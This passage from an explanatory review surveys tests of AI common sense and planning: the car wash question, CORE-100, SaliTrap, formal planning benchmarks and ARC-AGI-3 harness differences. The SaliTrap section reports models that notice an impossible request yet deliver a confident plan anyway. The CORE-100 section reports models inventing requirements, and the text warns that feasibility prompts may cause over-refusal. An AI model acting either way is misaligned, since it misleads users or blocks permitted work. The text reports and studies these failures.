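The widest test of the question came from Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through a single gateway. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models with no other instructions. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain why. The write-up recommends Opper's own product as a remedy, but the method is simple and Opper published the data.

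When asked once, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and, surprisingly, the small and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right. Ten runs are few enough that a model that fails one time in five would still get all ten right about 11% of the time.

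Most of the wrong answers praised walking as quick, cheap and good for the environment. A few came closer to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that driving might make sense if the user had to take the car through an automatic wash anyway, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Both answers mentioned that a car goes through a car wash but did not base the recommendation on that fact.

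Some of the right answers rested on bad reasoning. Perplexity's model Sonar chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times, Sonar's answers all gave the same argument but chose walking.

Opper also had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better, and GPT-5, at seven out of ten, did about as well.

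### Stating the task first

Jo, an independent researcher, tested what would get a correct answer from a model that always failed. Jo changed the distance to 100 metres and ran each version of the prompt 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no added instructions, the model was wrong every time. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made its answers slower but no better.

Jo then tried two additions to the adviser prompt. One said that the user was named Sarah, that she was at home, and that her 2022 Honda Civic was in the driveway. With these facts the model was right in 6 of 20 trials, or 30%. The other added no facts but told the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, a scheme called STAR that people use to prepare for job interviews. This raised the score to 17 of 20, or 85%. A gap that large between the two additions would arise by chance about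 one time in a thousand. Using both gave 95%, and a little more background brought the score to 100%.

Jo's explanation is that each token a model writes depends on the text so far, so once it has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation. In all 17 successful trials the task line was about the car, and in the three failures it was about the person. This doesn't prove that the line caused the answer, since something else could have influenced both. Extra writing alone probably doesn't explain the successes, because with the adviser prompt but without STAR, the model took nearly as long to answer and always failed.

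After each failure, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model that had failed all 20 trials with the bare prompt corrected itself in 19. Jo acknowledges that the question is leading, but the model needed no new information about car washes to correct itself.

STAR's success depended on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the same ten-line prompt. Jo then put STAR inside a longer prompt, the one for Jo's interview-coaching program InterviewMate, which had grown to more than 60 lines. With that prompt, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

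Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before working through the steps. In one informal test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive. This fits Jo's explanation well, but the main results fit it less neatly, because in the version that scored zero, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be there, even after the recommendation. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, and Jo did not test these instructions separately. The study does show that a fix can work perfectly in a short prompt but fail in the kind of prompt that real products use.

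### Driving for the wrong reason

All of these tests count "drive" as correct whatever the reason for it, even Sonar's argument about calories, so a model that always recommends driving would get full marks. To catch this, a tester can also ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car doesn't need to be there for that, so someone who understands the situation would walk.

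Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built their study around such comparisons. They began with seven open models, whose exact probabilities they could read, and varied the distance d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance they calculated

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. If the model treated the car's presence as a requirement, s would be negative at every distance, because the car has to be there whether the car wash is next door or in another city. What they found was a preference for walking that faded with distance, in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. It counted as one consideration among others, and at short range the distance usually outweighed it. Six of the seven models began to favour driving only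 somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash throughout, but it only weakly preferred walking even when the errand was coffee 10 metres away. It got the car wash right because it was more inclined to drive anywhere. These scores are for answers the models gave without writing anything first. In Wunderlich's test, which also required the model to give its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B chose to drive in only one of ten runs.

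Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, called CORE-100, that differ by only a few words. In one pair the object is either a couch, which is far too heavy to carry, or a lamp, and the better choice changes with it. Human raters had to agree on the right answer to both versions before a pair could go in. The score is called selectivity,

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often the model picks the more demanding option (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it picks that option when the requirement is absent. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always drives scores 0. The table gives four of the ten models, which Li and colleagues tested as they stood in July 2026.

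| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it applied requirements that weren't there about one time in six. All ten models added requirements more often than they missed them. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the questions were selected based on agreement among the same raters.

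Questions like the original one, where something has to be physically present at the destination, remained difficult. The models answered these correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of requirement, such as the shop offering the service. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

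Li and colleagues also used the pairs to test three prompt repairs on four models. One repair, rather like STAR, had the model break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could explain, and the gain was 0.04. Most of these models already caught nearly all the requirements and had little room to improve, whereas Jo's model started at zero, so this result doesn't refute Jo's. But Jo never asked a question to which "walk" was the right answer, so part of the 85% could be a general shift toward driving. The task lines about the car suggest that such a shift doesn't explain all of it.

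### Errands that cannot succeed

A benchmark called SaliTrap, from July 2026, uses a harsher kind of question. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, assembled 1,145 requests for plans or calculations that rest on something impossible. There are four kinds of trap:

- The tool lacks a property that the job needs, as when a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel.
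- The surroundings stop the tool from working, as when an expedition wants to navigate by compass in a powerful magnetic field.
- Time or the human body rules the plan out, as when a student plans to study the day after tomorrow to improve the result of an exam that is already over.
- The rules don't accept a substitute, as when a shopper wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement-park tokens.

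Each request hides the problem among details. The funnel request gives the funnel's diameter, the worker's pace and stride, the maximum load and the price per trip, then asks for the number of trips, the total cost and a staffing schedule. The right response is to say that sand runs out of an open funnel, without doing the calculations. The average request contains six numbers, and models did worse on requests with more numbers.

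Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap on 54.8% of the items, and GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues kept an item only if it made a strong model fail, and they rewrote items whose trap was too easy to spot. The rates therefore don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, and Wu and colleagues don't claim they do. The four models they used to select items were also among the 12 they tested, so the ranking is slightly unfair too.

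Many of the failures were not oversights. A judge model, which read each answer, found that on between 13% and 44% of the items, depending on the model, the answer recognised the problem early and then carried out the request anyway. This may be less serious than it sounds, since a user who reads that the funnel won't hold sand has at least had a warning, though one followed by a confident schedule for using it. Wu and colleagues measure the tendency with an index,

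SI = C / (C + L)

where C is the number of answers that recognise the trap early and comply, and L the number that recognise it only after getting absorbed in the details. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored 86.2%, which they describe as complying 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap. That overstates it, because the formula leaves out every answer in which the model recognised the trap and declined. With those included, GLM-5.1 complied in about 56% of the cases where it recognised the problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 17%, not 53.1%.

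Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models had the relevant knowledge. They returned to the cases where four of the models had recognised the trap early but complied, and asked again in three ways. In the first, they put a request to check feasibility before the original question. In the second, they told the model that the question contained a trap. In the third, they removed the errand, including its numbers and request for a plan, and asked only whether the underlying claim was realistic. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model then gave a fully correct response.

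| How the model was asked again | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to check feasibility | 60.1 | 89.6 | 98.8 | 92.9 |
| Told of a trap | 95.5 | 90.4 | 98.9 | 92.8 |
| Errand removed | 94.1 | 91.3 | 96.5 | 90.1 |

The last row is the most relevant, and its rates of 90.1% to 96.5% show that the models could nearly always state the fact they had failed to act on. However, this is unsurprising because they had already mentioned the trap in these cases. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test on answers that never mentioned the trap, which were more common for most models and most likely to reveal missing knowledge.

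SaliTrap also differs from the car wash question in that every request deserves an objection, whereas the trip to the car wash is possible and the user only needs the right one of two options. A model that found fault with everything could therefore do very well on SaliTrap. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions would work, GLM-5.1 improved from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 13.4% to 42.5%. But the test includes no feasible errands, so there is no way to tell whether the instruction also made the models reject sensible requests, and over-caution is the error that Li and colleagues found most often.

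### Is the question fair?

More than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey also said to walk. They answered a one-line question by pressing one of two buttons, and nobody would conclude that they don't know how a car wash works. Most of them would presumably realise their mistake as they were leaving. The same reasoning should apply to models, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that the knowledge is missing. But the answer is still no more useful, and a chat model doesn't make the trip, so it doesn't get the same chance to notice its mistake.

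Other critics blamed the wording. In *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM research scientist Marina Danilevsky argues that a model can hardly be expected to understand a deliberately murky question, and that users would go crazy if it always asked what they meant. CORE-100 gives this some support, because Li and colleagues' own car wash scenario was among 15 that failed its checks even after a rewrite. Those checks also covered how natural the wording sounded and how confident the raters were, so the failure doesn't show that people disagreed about the answer. Among the scenarios that passed, models still did badly when something had to be present. Ambiguity can't explain those results, because at least four of five raters had to agree on each scenario.

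Some newer models do pass. In Opper's test, Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time, while every other Claude model was wrong every time. GPT-5 was right in seven of ten runs, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were right in none. Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, says that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering, switched off. The results for Grok 4.1 fit this explanation well, since a version with reasoning scored eight out of ten and the version without it scored zero. But DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons first, avoided only 23.8% of SaliTrap's traps.

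The original question is now a poor test of a new model. Danilevsky says that "it's been learned", meaning that it has spread online and into training data. New questions of the same type are more informative, and in July 2026 most of the models that Li and colleagues tested still failed them. None of these studies includes a model released since then, so they don't show whether the newest systems have the same problem.

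### Having common sense and applying it

Claude Sonnet 4.5's trouble with the car wash is an example of an elicitation failure, in which a model has the knowledge it needs but does not use it. STAR added no facts about cars or car washes, so it could hardly have raised the score from 0% to 85% unless the model already knew the relevant facts. Adding the facts about Sarah's Honda helped much less, which also suggests that the model's main problem was not a lack of information. Like ChatGPT in 2023, later models can usually state the relevant facts when asked but don't always use them.

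In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether an unstated requirement applied to a question. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, but the strength of its signal correlated only weakly with the models' answers (0.13 and 0.22). A probe can pick up on differences in wording that have nothing to do with the requirement, so its accuracy alone doesn't prove that the models had worked out that the requirement applied.

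For a stronger test, researchers copied a model's internal activity on a prompt that stated the requirement into the same model as it processed the question without that statement. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by nearly 600 on average and had little effect on questions where the requirement didn't apply. Information about the requirement could therefore change that model's decision when researchers put it in the right place. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same test did almost nothing. Researchers could detect something related to the requirement in the model, but they couldn't make the answer depend on it by changing one layer. Both models are small, and larger commercial ones may work differently.

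The evidence suggests that recent models have a good deal of everyday knowledge but apply it unevenly, especially when a number or a familiar habit points to a different answer. By Brachman and Levesque's standard, they are still short of common sense, and teaching them more facts about car washes would do little to fix this.

In a conversation, the user can point out a missed requirement by asking how the car will get washed. An agent may act before anyone asks it such a question. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models as agents in 205 simulated scenarios, where the user's request sounds simple and the agent has to discover the unstated requirements by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. An agent that knows what the user needs can still fail to find the actions that achieve it, so the pass rate doesn't show how many failures came from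 overlooked requirements.

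## Describing a plan and producing one that works

An agent that understands what its user wants still has to find actions that achieve it. In everyday talk, a plan is a description of what someone intends to do, and it can have gaps that the person fills in along the way. For researchers who build planning programs, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal state, and one missing action can make it fail. Chat models learned from text that people wrote for other people, who are good at filling gaps, so a model could easily learn to write the first kind of plan without learning to write the second.

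### A package from Paris to London

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains planning with the example of a delivery. A truck has to take a package from Paris to London, and the plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. To check this plan, a computer needs a starting state, a goal and a precise list of possible actions. Suppose the truck and the package both start in Paris, and the map connects Paris to Calais and Calais to London, but not Paris to London directly. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the state.

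| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package in a city | The package and the truck are both there | The package is in the truck and no longer in the city |
| Drive from one city to another | The truck is in the first city, and the map connects the two | The truck is in the second city and no longer in the first |
| Unload the package in a city | The package is in the truck, and the truck is there | The package is in the city and no longer in the truck |

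"Load the package, drive to London, unload it" fails as a plan for this task, even though it sounds right and any courier could follow it. Driving between two cities requires the map to connect them directly, and it doesn't connect the starting city to London. A plan that works has four actions: load, drive to Calais, drive to London, unload.

A program called a validator catches such mistakes. VAL, the standard one, begins with the starting state and looks up the preconditions of the first action. If they all hold, it applies the effects to get a new state, then moves on to the second action. Here, loading passes and puts the package in the truck. Driving to London fails, and VAL reports the step and the condition that was not met. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write the rule as

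sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where s₀ is the starting state, aₜ is the action at step t, and γ gives the state that results. If a precondition of aₜ doesn't hold, γ gives no result and the plan is invalid. If every action passes, the plan is valid as long as the final state satisfies the goal.

The validator, VAL, doesn't compare the plan with a reference plan, so a pointless detour would pass if the map allowed it. It also checks the plan only against what someone has written down. If the Channel Tunnel is closed and the map doesn't show it, VAL will accept a plan that leaves the truck stuck in Calais.

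The hard part of the car wash question was noticing an unstated requirement. A planning task of this kind states every requirement, so ambiguity can't explain a failure. The difficulty is keeping track of the state as each action changes what is possible next, sometimes for hundreds of actions.

### Common sense as a source of steps

Two projects from 2022 suggested that everyday knowledge could provide much of what planning requires. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* asked language models how to do household chores in a simulated home. "Zero-shot" here means that the models got no further training for the task. When asked how to get a glass of milk, a large model can list sensible steps, such as walking to the kitchen and opening the fridge, without anyone programming in the fact that milk is kept cold. However, the simulator accepted only a fixed set of commands, and the models' wording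 often matched none of them, so the researchers replaced each step with the available command closest in meaning. Many more of the plans then ran, but human judges found a trade-off, since a plan that ran was not always a correct way to do the chore.

SayCan, from robotics researchers at Google, dealt with the same problem on a real robot. The robot had a list of skills, such as finding or picking up a particular object. At each step, the system gave every skill a score:

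score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill will succeed now)

A language model produced the first probability from the user's instruction and the steps so far. Value functions produced the second by estimating, from a robot's training, how likely a skill was to work in the current situation. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, describe the value functions' role as grounding high-level instructions.

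Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the robot might estimate a 0.1 chance of picking one up and a 0.9 chance of finding one. Multiplying each pair of numbers gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

The second probability is in effect a learned guess about whether the preconditions hold, but only for the next step. If a robot puts a plate on the only free shelf, and the kettle has to go there, the step is feasible and looks useful but makes the rest of the job harder. This matters less in chores because the robot can usually move the plate again. The two projects are therefore good evidence that language models can propose sensible steps, but weaker evidence that they can work out a long sequence of steps that depend on each other.

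### Blocks under strange names

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argued that language models could not produce plans that work. They gave the models tasks from automated planning, the branch of AI that writes programs to find plans, and checked the answers formally. Their best-known tests use Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks into specified towers. The hand can pick up a block, unstack it from another, put it down, or stack it on another, but it can only move a block with nothing on top (*AlgoPilot*, 2026).

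It is easy to leave out a step even in a simple plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) give an example with three blocks on a table and the goal of having block a on block b. They say this takes one action, stacking a on b. Under the usual rules it takes two, because the hand starts empty and has to pick up a first.

Language models often made this sort of mistake. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models of the GPT-4o generation, which do not reason at length before answering, on Blocksworld and four other kinds of task. Depending on the prompt, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold, like the truck's drive straight to London. Most of the failed plans had this flaw. Only 2.5% to 9% of the plans for solvable tasks consisted entirely of possible actions but missed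 the goal.

The critics also questioned whether the successes showed planning, since a model might have seen so much text about stacking blocks that it could produce a plan from memory. Their renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the same rules but replaces the names with unrelated words such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". This does not affect a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using the formal rules, because it does not use the meanings of the names. A language model that works from the stated rules should also be able to solve the renamed tasks, but according to Corrêa and colleagues, some early models could not solve a single one.

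*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the critics' explanation that language models retrieved something close to a plan from memory but could not simulate how actions change the world. The models therefore could not reliably produce correct plans by themselves, but they could still help, for instance by proposing plans for a validator to check. The critics also found that feedback from a sound validator improved a model's plans, while the model's own criticism made them worse. SayCan was similar in that a language model proposed steps and something else judged them.

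The renaming test was good evidence that the models of the time relied heavily on familiar words, and it was reasonable to doubt that they were planning. The test could be called unfair because "attack" and "succumb" have meanings of their own, which could mislead a person too, but a careful person with pencil and paper could still follow the rules.

### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and much harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems include stacking blocks (Blocksworld), running an elevator, making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The earlier critics' Blocksworld tasks had at most five blocks and could be solved in 16 steps or fewer, while the new ones had up to 477 blocks and some plans took more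 than 1,000 steps.

Each model got the formal rules, the task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the result. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string and repeated the whole test. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

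| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-3.5, the series ChatGPT came from, solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues attribute this increase mainly to training on problems that require reasoning. Some of the models' valid plans were more than 200 steps long. It is hard to see how a model could get that many actions right in a newly generated task without tracking the state in some way, so the claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds in its original form.

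Gemini and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, each did better in four of the eight domains. Gemini is ahead overall because of two of them, the sandwich tasks and Spanner, in which a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts at a gate. It solved 89 of the 90 tasks in these two domains, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. On the other six domains together, the planner was ahead by 181 to 156. Corrêa and colleagues note that the language models did especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. Once a model has found such a pattern, it can write a very long plan without searching through many alternatives. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and building the towers from scratch.

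### What the names contribute

The scores with random names show how much each model depended on the meanings of words. The number of tasks solved fell by 100% for GPT-4.1, 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reader can guess from a name like "drive" what an action needs and does, without seeing the formal rule. This common sense is useful, but a model that needs it will be unreliable when the words are unfamiliar or when a familiar word follows an unusual rule.

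Debnath and colleagues isolated this effect in an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, by replacing an increasing share of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks. The model solved 67.5% with the normal names, 47.5% with half of them replaced, and 40% with all of them replaced. It attempted every task, so the extra failures came from malformed or impossible actions. The exact percentages are uncertain with only 40 tasks, but the rules and the shortest solutions stayed the same, so the overall fall must come from the wording.

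Random names don't entirely rule out memory. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it still consistently recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, though never the other four. It might notice, for example, that a task about unnamed things on a grid had the structure of Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues warn that training on similar tasks may have helped in the recognised domains.

If that were the main explanation, Gemini should have lost many more tasks in the domains it did not recognise. But it lost seven in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. A person who noticed that a disguised puzzle works like Sokoban would also get credit for understanding the rules, and the renaming test was not meant to expose that kind of memory. The tasks were still harder for Gemini without the names, and its reasoning sometimes reached the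 limit of 65,536 tokens.

DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory just to run, while the classical planners typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory. A classical planner is the obvious choice for a company that already has its delivery rules in a formal language. A language model is more attractive when the rules exist only as ordinary text.

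### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. They point out that finding a shortest plan is much harder and that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, reached a more favourable conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro. They gave it Blocksworld tasks in which it had to dig certain blocks out of their towers and stack them in a new one. A fast classical planner called LAMA began to fail or give longer plans than necessary at around 25 such blocks, while Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100.

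The planners had only 60 seconds per task, however, and the main tasks had a convenient structure. Because each tower contained at most one of the required blocks, the length of the shortest plan was

C = Σ 2d(b) + 2(n − 1)

where n is the number of required blocks and d(b) is how many other blocks lie on top of block b. Moving each of those out of the way takes two actions, and so does placing each required block except the bottom one, which was already on the table. If there are three required blocks, with 0, 2 and 4 others on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 actions. Anyone who sees this pattern can write down a shortest plan without searching for it.

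When two required blocks shared each tower, Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks, but the share it solved in the fewest steps fell from 21% to 10%. Even 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that models track the optimum "with near-perfect precision". The results show that Gemini can find an efficient method when one is available, but they don't remove the caveat about shortest plans in general.

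### What remains of the critics' case

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues had already tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They found, according to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, that reasoning models were much better than earlier ones but still unreliable on larger and renamed problems. They do not seem to have published a direct reply to Corrêa and colleagues, but other researchers have found evidence for parts of their case.

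Some recent models still do badly on renamed tasks. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks by itself, but GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. GPT-5.4 solved all of them as part of a system that translated the task into a formal language and passed it to a classical planner, an approach close to what the critics had recommended. The 33% may be somewhat too low, because another language model marked each plan by comparing it with a reference answer and could have rejected valid plans that differed from it. But that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points, since both models were marked in the same way.

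Models have also often failed to recognise when a task has no solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made some of their delivery tasks impossible, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city. Across all their domains, the models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts. These were older models, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, had also recognised only 27% of impossible Blocksworld tasks. The scores of Corrêa and colleagues can't show whether newer models are better at this, because they count only valid plans.

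The two abilities may develop separately. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models that reasoned for longer were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change, but hardly any better at judging whether a goal could be reached at all. Trying one plan and seeing it fail doesn't show that no plan exists. The largest commercial models may have overcome this weakness, but success at finding plans doesn't prove it.

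### Games without instructions

All of these tests give the rules in advance, but an agent often has to discover them. For example, an agent booking a flight may have to use the airline's website to learn that it drops reservations after ten minutes. In such cases, the agent has to take some actions to find out what happens, and remember the results.

Agents can be poor at checking the current state even when the information is easy to get. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also let their models carry out tasks one action at a time, with tools for looking up the rules and the current state. The models could have written a complete plan first and then followed it, so acting should not have been harder than planning. Yet the best success rate fell from 78% for planning to 40% for acting. The models checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised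 them to check when unsure. A single impossible action ended the attempt, which made the test strict but also gave the models a good reason to check before acting.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games with no written rules, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Some games also have an undo button. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The instructions for AI models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

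The games avoid words, numbers and everyday objects, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can block each other, so knowing about fridges or car washes is no help. For each level, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the number needed by a typical person among those who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can consider each move for as long as it likes.

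The Foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The best model at the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the Foundation's April revision. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. Under the second set, at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept short notes on where things were, what each control moved, and what to do next.

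This is strong evidence that a model can now discover unfamiliar rules and plan with them. ARC Prize says it does not show that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are fully predictable, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. By contrast, an airline's website can change overnight, and other passengers are trying to book the same seat. The 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 per attempted game, plus a $5 bonus for finishing.

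### One model, two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses, ARC Prize's word for the scaffolds that connect a model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the record gets too long, the adapter condenses it, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

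OpenAI had complained about the standard arrangement in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its argument.

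| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. The reasoning setting made almost no difference in the adapter.

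But the adapter alone can't explain Astra's 99.9%. Sol used the same two features and reached only 38.3%, on games that the Foundation describes as easier than the private ones used for Astra. Under the standard conditions, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the model itself had improved a great deal. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference that reflects both the improved model and the change of harness.

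ARC Prize had good reason to keep its harness simple, since someone who knows a game can build the solution into the software around the model. In one early test, a custom harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The adapter contains no advice about the games. It preserves what the model has worked out, as OpenAI's products do in ordinary use. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapter better shows what Astra can do in practice.

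The same weights can score 62.7% or 98.6% at the same reasoning setting, depending on software that never chooses a move. Both scores therefore reflect the setup as well as the model, since even the 62.7% depends on a decision about what the model may remember.

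## How chat models were turned into agents

The software that raised Astra's score is one of several parts developers have added to language models to turn them into agents. ChatGPT launched with some of these parts, and researchers had already built early versions of most of the others.

### The parts of an agent

The table lists what the flight-rebooking agent needs and where each part comes from.

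| Part | In ChatGPT at release? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Yes | Pretraining on text |
| Following instructions | Yes | Training on human examples and rankings |
| Tool calls | No | Examples or further training, plus software that runs the calls |
| Loop of reasoning and action | No | The scaffold |
| Memory | Within one conversation | Notes, summaries and files in the scaffold |
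| Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks | No | Further training, mostly since 2024 |

The agent's general knowledge includes the fact that a wedding guest has to arrive before the ceremony. Because the model follows instructions, the traveller can write "rebook me" instead of a program. Both abilities are older than ChatGPT. GPT-3 had much of the knowledge in 2020, and InstructGPT was following instructions by early 2022.

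A tool call is a request, like the flight search, that the model writes and the scaffold carries out. The model has to write these requests in the right format, which it can learn from extra training or from a few examples in its prompt.

The loop that runs these calls and returns the results is the simplest part. A programmer can write it in a few lines, including a step limit in case the model never finishes.

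Memory is harder because a model's parameters don't change while it works, so anything it needs to remember about the task has to be in its input. The input has a maximum length, and a long task can produce more text than fits. The scaffold then has to drop some of the text, condense it, or save it in files that the model can open later. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differed mainly in how they did this.

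Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks changes the model itself. The agent attempts the same task many times, and a program or a judge scores each attempt at the end. In its basic form, the training then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ)

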